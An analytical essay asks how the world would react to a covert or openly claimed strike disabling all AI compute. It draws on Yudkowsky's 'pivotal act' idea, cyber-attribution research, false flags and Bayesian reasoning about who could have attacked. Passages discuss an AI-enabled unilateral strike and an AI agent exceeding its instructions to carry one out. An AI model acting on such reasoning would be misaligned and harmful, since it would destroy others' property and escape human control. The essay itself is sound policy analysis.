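# Covert or Openly Claimed: How the World Would React to a Strike on Global AI Compute

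## The two ways of carrying out a strike, and where the question arose

AI compute is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. A strike is any deliberate cyber or physical act that disables AI compute belonging to others. Some writers on AI risk have discussed a strike on all the world's AI compute at once, as a way to stop anyone from building an AI system that people could not control. A strike is claimed if whoever carries it out publicly accepts responsibility, before or after the act, and unclaimed if they stay silent or deny it.

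No one has carried out a strike on this scale. Predictions of how governments, armed forces and publics would react are therefore based on smaller events, most of them cyber attacks, and on reasoning about the interests of those who would lose their machines.

### Who owns AI compute, and where it stands

Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, and people often call all AI chips "GPUs", although Google and Amazon design other kinds. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, roughly half of them from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, the H100, cost $34,000 at release.

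Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the unit as an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specification. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, if chips take about three months to go into service. The stock is certainly larger now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

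Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by country instead, and reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Ownership and location do not match exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies commonly build abroad, and that some of the largest sites outside the United States are in Malaysia. The "Chinese" compute in the ownership figures belongs to companies based in China, not necessarily to the Chinese state. Smuggling makes the figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute there.

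Most of the property destroyed in a global strike would thus belong to American companies and be on American soil. The US government would be the main victim, whoever carried it out. If an American AI developer did, the US government would also be the developer's host state, the government of the country where it is based and whose laws it is under.

The companies that build the most advanced models mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. If a developer in that position disabled the world's AI compute, it would be wrecking hardware that belongs to the companies it rents from.

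A strike would also affect many people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million or so H100-equivalents in operation. Google and Meta have advanced AI laboratories too, but much of the remaining hardware serves cloud customers or selects the posts and advertisements people see online. Even at OpenAI, about half the compute in 2025 went to running its products for around a billion users. Those users would notice a strike within minutes, probably before any government commented. A strike would also threaten a large investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

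### The pivotal act

The idea of disabling all this hardware in one stroke comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects that advanced AI will by default kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, perhaps five other developers will be able to build a system that could destroy the world about two years after the leading developer can. If a careful developer builds a safe system and stops there, the danger remains, because a careless one will catch up. Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among the leaders to hold back only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide.

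Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first has a powerful, controllable AI must use it, while few such systems exist, for one very large action that prevents anyone else from building a lethal AI. The term for such an action is "pivotal act". By this argument, smaller and more acceptable measures, such as using AI to improve public debate, would leave a careless developer free to go ahead. Yudkowsky's usual example of a big enough act is burning, or melting, all the GPUs in the world.

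Yudkowsky has said that he uses the example because it is unrealistic. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people will discuss as respectable, so he picked one he could honestly disown when somebody took offence. He also thinks it a poor choice on technical grounds. In his version, an AI would have to run microscopic machines safely across the open environment of the whole planet. Aligning an AI to do that (making it reliably do what its operators intend) is harder than a pivotal act requires. The example gives a rough estimate, deliberately a little high, of how much power a sufficient act would take. Yudkowsky uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they would still work on a system that capable.

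So it would be a mistake to read the melting of GPUs as a plan, or as Yudkowsky's advice, but the political difficulty it exposes does not depend on the microscopic machines. Yudkowsky says he does not see how the owners of any large AI company, or the governments over them, would knowingly go along with such an act. He found it easier to imagine the head of a laboratory forming a secret team, or making an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore, though he suggested even this without much confidence. Readers pressed him on whether the authorities would simply arrest the team and seize its AI, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has objected to developers forming such intentions at all. Much of this discussion assumes that the world would know who carried out the strike, but those responsible could try to hide their role.

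### Secrecy before the act and secrecy after it

An attacker might hide an operation, its sponsor, or both. The political scientists Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, separate the two kinds of secrecy with a distinction that American soldiers and intelligence officers already use. An operation is clandestine if the attacker conceals it while planning it and carrying it out, and covert if the attacker conceals who sponsored it. An operation is often both, but it can be clandestine without being covert if the attacker prepares in secret, acts, and then claims responsibility.

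An attacker nearly always has to keep a cyber operation secret beforehand, because a victim who knows exactly what is coming can repair the weakness, but whether to keep it secret afterwards is a political choice. Poznansky and Perkoski illustrate the range of choices with three cases. China denied any part in the theft of millions of American federal employees' records. Current and former American officials acknowledged Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but only on condition of anonymity. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group, put its own logo on the websites it broke into.

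Whether an attacker claims an attack depends largely on whether it needs the victim to do anything. Spying, theft and damage to infrastructure succeed without the victim's cooperation, so a claim brings little benefit and may lose the attacker its access. An attacker who wants to coerce the victim has more reason to claim an attack, because proof of a past attack makes the threat of another believable. A strike on AI compute combines the two situations. The attacker can disable the chips without anyone's consent, but keeping the world without them requires the consent of the owners, who could order more. A strike that caused only a short pause would not be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. An attacker would therefore lean towards silence if it were thinking of the first day, but would have a reason to claim the strike if it were thinking of the next ten years.

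Poznansky and Perkoski expect politically motivated groups to claim attacks more often than states do, because such groups have to prove they can do what they threaten and their members are scattered and hard to punish, whereas a state is a visible target that cannot move. An AI developer fits neither description well. Outsiders might doubt that a private company could carry out such an attack, which gives it a motive to claim one. Yet the company has offices, staff, bank accounts and a host state, so it is nearly as easy to find as a government and much easier to shut down. The 2016 framework covers states, hacker collectives and criminals, so applying it to an AI company is an educated guess.

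As a middle course, the attacker could privately tell the victim that it was responsible. Poznansky and Perkoski see advantages in this. A government that can pretend not to know who hit it can give way without pressure at home to retaliate, and rivals often collude in keeping such secrets to avoid escalation. This would be hard to arrange after a global strike. The victims would include several governments and at least five of the world's largest companies, and a secret shared that widely seems unlikely to last while hundreds of millions of people are demanding an explanation.

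### The courses open to the author

An attacker has several options between complete silence and a public warning in advance, and each gives the rest of the world something different to react to.

- The author says nothing. Other people supply the explanations, and officials or insiders may leak the truth later, as happened with Stuxnet.
- The author denies involvement and makes the strike look like the work of someone else, which is a false flag. Investigators then face planted evidence as well as missing evidence, and an innocent party faces an accusation.
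- The author claims the strike under a pseudonym. In the attack on Sony Pictures over the film *The Interview*, a group calling itself the "Guardians of Peace" made explicit demands while North Korea, the main suspect, denied responsibility. The demands partly succeeded all the same. A pseudonym lets the author state a purpose and make threats, but it gives governments nobody to arrest or negotiate with in person.
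- A named AI developer claims the strike. The world then has a claimant with an address, and the developer's host state has to decide at once whether to disown it.
- A coalition of states claims the strike. Courts and police matter less here, and armies and alliances matter more.
- States announce the strike in advance under an agreement. They publish a limit on AI development and warn that they will disable compute used to break it. A related proposal of 2025, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

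The last course is possible, even though a warning greatly helps the victim, because the members of an agreement need only publish the conditions under which they would act. They can keep the time and means secret, so the details of the strike remain clandestine while its sponsorship is known from the start.

A strike claimed under a pseudonym falls between the two main cases. The world hears a reason for it, but for investigative and legal purposes it remains unclaimed until somebody establishes who is behind the name. An attacker who stays silent can still come forward a year later, whereas a credible public claim is hard to take back. The risk of waiting is that others may claim the strike first. Poznansky and Perkoski note that it is common for several terrorist organisations to compete for credit for a single attack, and an unclaimed strike on the world's AI would be tempting to claim.

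### What follows from silence, and what follows from a claim

After an unclaimed strike, the first task is attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack and with what confidence. That takes time, and governments would form suspicions before it was complete, based on who had the ability and who stood to gain. They would be under pressure from companies that had lost their hardware and from a public that had lost services it used every day. A government that retaliates at this stage may hit the wrong party. If it hits an innocent country, that country would see an unprovoked attack and might well retaliate, which could start a conflict between two states that had no part in the original strike.

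Uncertainty can also hold governments back. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski says that doubt about the culprit made it hard for the United States to take a firm stand on Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 American election. It is far from obvious which of the two effects would be stronger after a loss this large. The doubt could also last. Perkoski notes that scholars still learn important details of covert operations from documents released decades later, and thinks the truth about present-day state cyber operations may take another 30 or 40 years to emerge.

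When someone claims a strike, governments must first decide whether to believe the claim. If they conclude that the claimant is lying or covering for someone else, they must go back to investigating, with the claimant as an additional suspect. If they believe the claim, the dispute moves to responsibility. Where the claimant is a company, other countries will ask whether its host state ordered the strike, allowed it or merely failed to prevent it, and whether that state will hand over the people involved. The state may refuse. After the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, which investigators traced to non-state groups in Russia, the Russian authorities did not cooperate or hand anyone over.

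Both sides will then make demands. Owners will want compensation, prosecutors will want arrests, and governments will want whatever technology made the strike possible. The claimant presumably acted to stop dangerous AI permanently, so it will want a promise that nobody rebuilds.

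## How investigators establish who carried out an attack

Investigators of a cyber attack begin with damaged machines and try to work back to whoever gave the order. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide this work into three layers. Technical analysts find out how the attack worked. Operational analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to judge what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. Senior officials then decide who was responsible, and why. Technical evidence alone often shows how an intruder got in but seldom reveals a motive, so conclusions about responsibility and motive, which a president most needs, are also the least certain.

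Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail to. Each government decides for itself how certain it must be before it acts.

### From technical traces to a named culprit

The technical clues include the intruder's programs, the servers they contacted and the commands still in a machine's memory. Some clues point to the intruders' working hours or language. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's control system was active during Shanghai office hours and idle at lunchtime. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, and investigators mostly use them to support a theory they already hold. Intruders' mistakes are more valuable.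 The FBI was watching when a leader of the hacking group Anonymous forgot to switch on the software that hid his internet address.

Analysts also compare an attack with earlier ones, because attackers reuse code and servers to save effort. This can produce a lead within days. WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment, appeared in May 2017. Three days later, a Google researcher pointed out that an early version shared code with the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Comparison is less useful when the code is widely available or the attacker has no history, as would be the case for an AI developer carrying out its first attack. Investigators would then have to rely more on asking who had the rare skills needed.

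Intelligence agencies can use evidence from outside the victim's computers. In 1998 the FBI discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts from American military and research networks, and was at first overwhelmed. The Defense Department joined the case in early 1999 and added intercepted communications and human sources. It even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these additional sources made it possible to attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. This is their main reason for thinking that states with strong intelligence services attribute attacks better than even very capable companies.

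Companies have also identified attackers. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced a hacker's nickname to a named man, then used the man's online photographs to place him at a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai. Cyberattacks involve no uniforms or aircraft markings, so identifying one person may be the only way to identify the organisation responsible.

Judging motive is harder. Investigators have to test rival explanations, and they tend to find the culprit they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists sabotaged the state oil company, then assume without enough evidence that Iran gave the order. The damage is also an unreliable guide to what the attacker wanted. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyber attacks work indirectly and in several stages, which makes it hard to judge culpability even after investigators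 have identified the attacker. After a global strike, they would need to know whether the attacker meant to disable all the world's AI compute, or aimed at one rival and lost control of the weapon. NotPetya, a destructive program from June 2017, began in Ukraine and then crippled companies across the world.

The findings then go to decision-makers with a stated level of confidence. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% and "almost certain" means 95% or more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that Lazarus was behind WannaCry, and almost certain that the Russian military was behind NotPetya. A government that acts on a "highly likely" finding accepts a roughly 10 to 20% chance that it has the wrong culprit.

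### The decision to publish

A government that is sure who carried out an attack may still keep that to itself. On 13 April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car full of hacking equipment, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The evidence was very strong, but the Dutch government waited until 4 October to make it public. Meanwhile, it worked with Britain and the United States to gather support, and within a day of the announcement 17 other states and two international organisations had backed the three countries.

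Governments weigh several considerations when deciding when to accuse an attacker publicly. Going public can show an adversary how its operation was discovered, and an intelligence agency may lose its source as a result. An accusation may help or harm ongoing negotiations. It also leads people to expect a response, which is awkward if the government has none ready. States have not agreed on common rules for these decisions. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a comparison of the practice of four countries, counts 164 official attributions, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. The comparison does not include China, which would be among the victims of a global strike.

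Public attributions are often disputed. The security researcher Florian Egloff argues in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that secrecy is the main cause. Agencies withhold their evidence to protect their methods, which makes it easier for the accused state, and anyone else with a political or commercial motive, to offer another explanation. The public record is also lopsided, because victims hide attacks and security companies, most of them Western, rarely expose Western operations. Someone in Beijing or Moscow therefore has reason to distrust the record as a whole, even when a particular finding is correct.

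After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea but released little of its evidence. Several private experts publicly doubted the claim, and one company pointed to former employees instead. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, answered that the hackers had sometimes failed to disguise their connections, which exposed internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korea's networks since 2010. If so, the government had much better evidence than it could make public.

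Governments can also contradict themselves about who carried out an attack. In December 2020 investigators found that spies had entered American agencies' networks through an update to software from the company SolarWinds. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia within a week, but President Trump suggested the next day that it might have been China.

Egloff also draws on Marcus Schulzke, who argues that people dislike ambiguity about a threatening event and settle on an explanation before good evidence arrives. They tend to accept the explanation political leaders give, and to blame a country they already regard as hostile. A correct attribution that comes months later has to replace what people already believe. After a global strike, officials who spoke in the first week would strongly influence what people believed from then on, whatever investigators found.

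### How long public attribution takes

The table gives the delay for five well-known attacks, counted from the day the attack began or, for SolarWinds and Sony, the day it came to light. Viasat is a satellite company whose modems Russia disabled as its army invaded Ukraine.

| Attack | Began or came to light | Formal public attribution | Blamed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, by the FBI | North Korea | 25 days |
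| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017, by the White House | North Korea | 221 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by Britain and the United States | Russian military | 233 days |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021, by the White House | Russian foreign intelligence | 123 days |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, by the EU, Britain and the United States | Russia | 75 days |

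These figures overstate how long it takes to identify a likely attacker. In the WannaCry case, the shared code came to light in three days, and the Washington Post reported after about a month that the US National Security Agency had linked the attack to North Korea with moderate confidence. The other six months were spent on gathering firmer evidence, politics and coordination with allies. Victims can assign blame much faster when they are in a hurry. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, although Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces and needed little convincing. In the SolarWinds case, American agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days, well before the formal statement.

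A global strike would create far more urgency than any of these attacks, so a first official judgement might come in days or weeks, but that could still be too slow. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised the use of force within three days, and the US began bombing Afghanistan 23 days after that. The Viasat attack is the most sobering case because Western governments took 75 days to formally blame Russia, even though the attack was on hardware and Russia, the obvious beneficiary, invaded Ukraine the same morning.

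Leaders under pressure may not wait for the investigation. Rid and Buchanan warn that political developments can outpace attribution, and they cite the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The police caught the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, at once, but nobody had established whether the Serbian state had sent him. On 13 July an Austrian official sent to examine the evidence reported that nothing proved the Serbian government's complicity. Ten days later Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline, and within a month and a half of the murder most of Europe was at war.

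### How investigators recognised a false flag

The best-known false flag cyber attack used Olympic Destroyer, a program that disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It took down the Games' website and wireless network. Security companies soon found features in it that resembled the work of several North Korean and Chinese groups. The strongest clue was a hidden block of data that programming tools leave in the files they produce. It exactly matched one in a file from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

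Kaspersky's researchers found that that block did not match the rest of the program. It described an older set of programming tools than the one that had produced the surrounding code. Somebody had evidently copied it from the Lazarus file to make North Korea look guilty. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Britain said their unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

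The deception failed, but the official accusation took 32 months. American intelligence officials seem to have seen through it much sooner, since the Washington Post reported just 15 days after the ceremony that they believed Russia was responsible. Even 15 days is a long time if the planted clue points to a nuclear power and the victim has just lost most of its AI compute. The case also suggests that quick attribution is generally easy to mislead, because analysts are likely to find a single striking match first, and here that match was the one piece of evidence the attacker had planted.

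### Whether a global strike could stay anonymous

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues in *Tipping the scales* (2015) that the most serious attacks are the least likely to remain anonymous. Minor anonymous attacks are common, he notes, but very damaging ones are rare. One reason is that victims search harder for the attacker when the damage is greater, and a state that has suffered a disaster will do almost anything to find the culprit. Large operations are also harder to hide because they need more preparation and more deceptions, any of which can fail. Lindsay concludes that deterrence tends to work against serious attacks but not minor ones. Rid and Buchanan reach a similar view by looking at how investigators work. They argue that damage largely determines how much effort goes into a case, and that a single mistake can expose an intruder.

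A global strike would probably not stay anonymous. It would be the most expensive act of sabotage in history, it would leave evidence in many countries, and its victims would include the governments with the best intelligence services. Some of the best private investigators work for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which would be among those that lost the most.

However, the strike might destroy some of the tools needed to investigate it. Security teams now use AI models to read logs and analyse malware, and those models would be gone. The loss looks serious but bearable, because most logs and intelligence archives are on ordinary servers that do not depend on AI chips, and investigators solved every case in the table without today's AI systems. A strike that wrecked whole data centres would be worse, because ordinary servers are often in the same buildings and the evidence on them could be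 destroyed too. The companies' experts would also be busy restoring systems at hospitals and banks, and Rid and Buchanan note that top forensic skills are scarce even in normal times.

Two other doubts seem to me more serious than the loss of computing.

Rid and Buchanan expect attribution to take longer the more sophisticated the attacker is, and anyone able to disable the world's AI compute would be more capable than any attacker on record. Lindsay's argument concerns operations that people plan and run, and nobody knows how often a very advanced AI would make the kind of mistake that exposes human attackers. Politics could also hinder attribution, because the United States and China would each hold part of the evidence and each might suspect the other of withholding or doctoring its share. One government could then be confident it knew who carried out the attack while the rest of the world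 argued about it for years.

### Records held by AI developers

When attackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may have a record of their instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and its investigators spent about ten days mapping the operation and closing the accounts behind it. They concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The group had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work.

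Such records can help with the hardest part of attribution, because they show what an attacker asked for and in what order. Anthropic also made a public accusation about two months after detecting the attack, faster than governments did in most of the cases above. But linking an account to a state still depended on the company's own judgement, and security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its claims.

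The value of these records would depend on whose AI the attacker had used. They exist only where a developer runs the model for its customers, so there may be none for a model that anyone can download. If the attacker were itself an AI developer, the records would be in the suspect's hands, and the authorities would probably try to seize those of every leading laboratory within days. If the attack were carried out by an AI agent, a system that performs long tasks on its own, investigators would also have to identify the model, find out who was operating it, and establish whether the operator had ordered the attack or the agent had gone beyond its instructions. If the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the company operating it could honestly deny having ordered the strike.

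### Arrests in the Starlink case

When an attack is physical, ordinary police work can be faster than any of this. On 23 September 2026 a fire damaged a ground station of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026) reports that on 12 October Polish officials announced the arrest of two Turkish citizens in Germany. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister who oversees Poland's intelligence services, said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was behind the fire. Poland assigned blame 19 days after the attack, sooner than in any of the five cases in the table.

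The steps in between were conventional. According to *Prokuratura* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, prosecutors opened their investigation on 25 September and were ready to charge the two men by early October. They did not know where the men were, so they issued European arrest warrants. Other countries then helped, unlike Russia after the attacks on Estonia. Reuters' *Germany detains fourth person over Starlink fire in Poland, RMF FM reports* (2026) cites a Polish broadcaster's report that two more people were detained, one of them a woman in Berlin. *Turkey detains 85 after raids on gang suspected over Starlink fire* (Jones, 2026) describes police raids across 30 Turkish provinces on 27 October. German prosecutors said on 3 December that they had handed the two men over to Poland, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Niemcy/ Prokuratura* (2026).

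The arrests did less to establish who was behind the fire. Poland blamed Russia about three weeks before the man suspected of commissioning it was taken into custody in Germany. In December German prosecutors still described the Russian link as a suspicion. Der Spiegel reported that the two men might belong to the Daltons, a Turkish gang, or have been hired by people close to it, and that the gang might have been working for Russian intelligence. Poland may well have secret evidence that settles the matter. ABC News notes that Russia often uses intermediaries for sabotage, and that some of those caught say they did not know Moscow had hired them. If a strike on AI compute relied on hired saboteurs, the police might catch some of them within weeks and still learn little about who had paid for it.

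## What the attacker's capability reveals

Investigators who have neither a confession nor an intercepted order can still ask who was able to carry out the attack. After a strike on the world's AI compute many people would start with that question, because so few organisations could plausibly have done it. The argument goes like this:

1. The strike required a certain ability, X.
2. Only a few actors have X.
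3. So one of those actors carried out the strike.

A strike might appear to require an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than any human team. If only one developer is known to have such a model, people could infer that this developer was responsible before anyone has examined a single machine. But the inference is sound only if it is certain that the strike required such a model and that nobody else has one, and if nobody else could have used that developer's model. In practice all of this is uncertain, so it helps to state the argument in probabilities.

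### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. An analyst starts with two numbers for each suspect. The prior is the probability, before considering the new evidence, that the suspect carried out the attack. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the suspect was responsible. The analyst multiplies the two numbers for each suspect, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the posterior, or revised probability.

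The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose there are three suspects, two rival states and a leading AI developer. States have carried out most of the worst cyber attacks on record, so each state gets a prior of 0.45 and the developer gets 0.10. The evidence is that the strike displayed a skill nobody had seen before. If a state had attacked with its own tools, the chance of a strike like that is 0.02. If the developer had attacked with its best model, the chance is 0.4. The developer's posterior is then

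(0.10 × 0.4) ÷ (0.45 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.4) = 0.04 ÷ 0.058 ≈ 0.69

The evidence turns the developer from the least likely suspect into the most likely one. The odds that the developer did it start at 1 to 9. The evidence is 20 times as probable if the developer did it as if a state did, so the odds become 20 to 9.

Now suppose that either state could have stolen or commandeered the developer's model. The states are then no longer limited by their own tools, and the likelihood for each rises to 0.2. The evidence is only twice as probable if the developer carried out the attack as it is if a state did. The odds that the developer did it are therefore 2 to 9, and its posterior probability falls to about 0.18. The table adds two variations. In one, only State A could have obtained the model. In the other, neither state could, but there is a 5% prior probability that the attacker is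 someone not on the list who is as capable as the developer.

| Assumption | State A | State B | Developer | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer could use the model | 16% | 16% | 69% | – |
| Both states could have obtained it | 41% | 41% | 18% | – |
| Only State A could have obtained it | 65% | 6% | 29% | – |
| A capable suspect is missing from the list | 11% | 11% | 52% | 26% |

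Even the 69% is a weak basis for retaliation. British intelligence analysts would call it "likely", a step below the "highly likely" they used in their finding on WannaCry. Reaching 90% would require evidence 81 times as probable in an attack by the developer as in one by a state. The prior matters just as much. No AI developer is known to have sabotaged its rivals' hardware, so an analyst might give the developer a prior of 1%, which the same evidence would raise to only about 17%.

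An analyst can also easily count one fact twice, by giving the developer a high prior because it has the best AI and then raising the probability again because the strike needed the best AI. The prior should reflect motive and past behaviour, and AI capability should be counted only once.

### Whether the strike needed a rare ability

Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the classic case of an attack whose sophistication pointed to a state. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about, when most malicious programs exploited none. It carried digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so computers accepted it as legitimate. It damaged only equipment whose industrial controllers were set up like those at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Whoever built it must have known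 a secret nuclear site in detail, and probably had centrifuges to practise on. Within months several analysts had concluded that a state was behind it. In June 2012 the New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built it together.

Sophistication ruled out criminals and hobbyists, but it could not have singled out the United States and Israel, because several other states had good programmers and capable spies. People suspected those two because they most wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and leaks later supported the suspicion. The attacker's most revealing capability was its knowledge of a particular plant. Such knowledge has to come from spies or insiders, and few governments would have gone to the trouble of collecting it. If a global strike depended mainly on an AI model, by contrast, anyone with the model's file and enough chips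 to run it would have the crucial capability.

Officials sometimes overestimate the skill behind an attack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into several American military networks. Senior officials feared that Iraq was responsible. The FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had been coaching them.

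A more recent example, the sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines, is still before the courts. On 26 September 2022, explosions on the Baltic seabed ruptured three of the four pipes built to carry gas from Russia to Germany. The pipes were 70 to 80 metres down, and many observers assumed that only a state could have reached them. Denmark and Sweden told the United Nations that the blasts probably involved several hundred kilograms of explosives. According to NV's *Croatian court cancels extradition of Ukrainian Zhuravlov*, Poland and Ukraine accused Russia, while Moscow blamed "the Anglo-Saxons".

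German prosecutors now describe a much smaller operation. According to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026), they allege that a team sailed from Rostock on a yacht rented with forged identity papers and set off at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each. dpa-AFX's *Nord-Stream-Prozess* (2026) reports that a mine-clearance diver from the German armed forces testified as an expert on 10 November 2026 that, in his opinion, skilled divers could place explosives at depths of up to 80 metres without great difficulty.

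If he is right, the sabotage required a boat and a few well-trained divers, which many navies and some private groups could supply. Evidence about ability then hardly helps distinguish between the suspects. The probability that each suspect did it stays close to the initial estimate, which was mostly a guess about motive.

The early belief that a state was behind the explosions may still prove correct. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) cites a report by the German broadcaster ZDF, which has seen the indictment, that unspecified Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the sabotage. President Volodymyr Zelensky has denied Ukrainian involvement. If the court accepts the indictment, the Western governments that first blamed Russia will have been right that a state was responsible, but that state will be Ukraine, which they were arming.

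The trial of Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer whom prosecutors regard as the ringleader, opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, more than four years after the explosions. The charges include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes. According to Meduza, his lawyers say he had nothing to do with the sabotage and was in Ukraine at the time. *Sledstvie podveli* (Boikov and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that the hearings will run until June 2027. The court had held almost a third of them by early December and had set no date for a verdict.

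Germany has issued seven arrest warrants, but Kuznietsov is the only suspect on trial. Polish police arrested a diver, Volodymyr Zhuravlov, in September 2025, but a Warsaw court refused to extradite him. Croatian police arrested him in August 2026. NV reports that a court in Pula approved his extradition, but that an appeals court cancelled the ruling on 23 November and told the Pula court to get further clarification from Germany. Denmark and Sweden had closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone.

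### How long an ability stays exclusive

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company gave access only to a closed network of partners. Someone investigating an attack that week could have listed the few organisations known to have such a tool.

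The list would soon have grown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from hostile actors, and agreed.

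Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Across abilities in general, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026.

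The gap is so short partly because developers learn from one another's models. They can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*.

These figures come from tests of much easier tasks than disabling the world's AI compute, so they do not show that anyone could have done the same six months after a strike, or six months after the attacker's model came out. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a small lead could grow very quickly once a developer's AI systems take over AI research. Delaney also notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even with the same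 models, because it has fewer chips. An ability that requires running a very large model on hundreds of thousands of chips would stay exclusive for longer than one that requires only a few servers.

Investigators would also have to establish who had the ability on the day of the strike. Most of the formal accusations in the previous section came between two and eight months after the attack, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. By the time a government was ready to accuse a developer, the developer might be able to point to several rivals with similar models, even though none of them had one at the time of the strike. Testing those rivals' models could also be difficult, since the strike would have destroyed most of the hardware that runs them.

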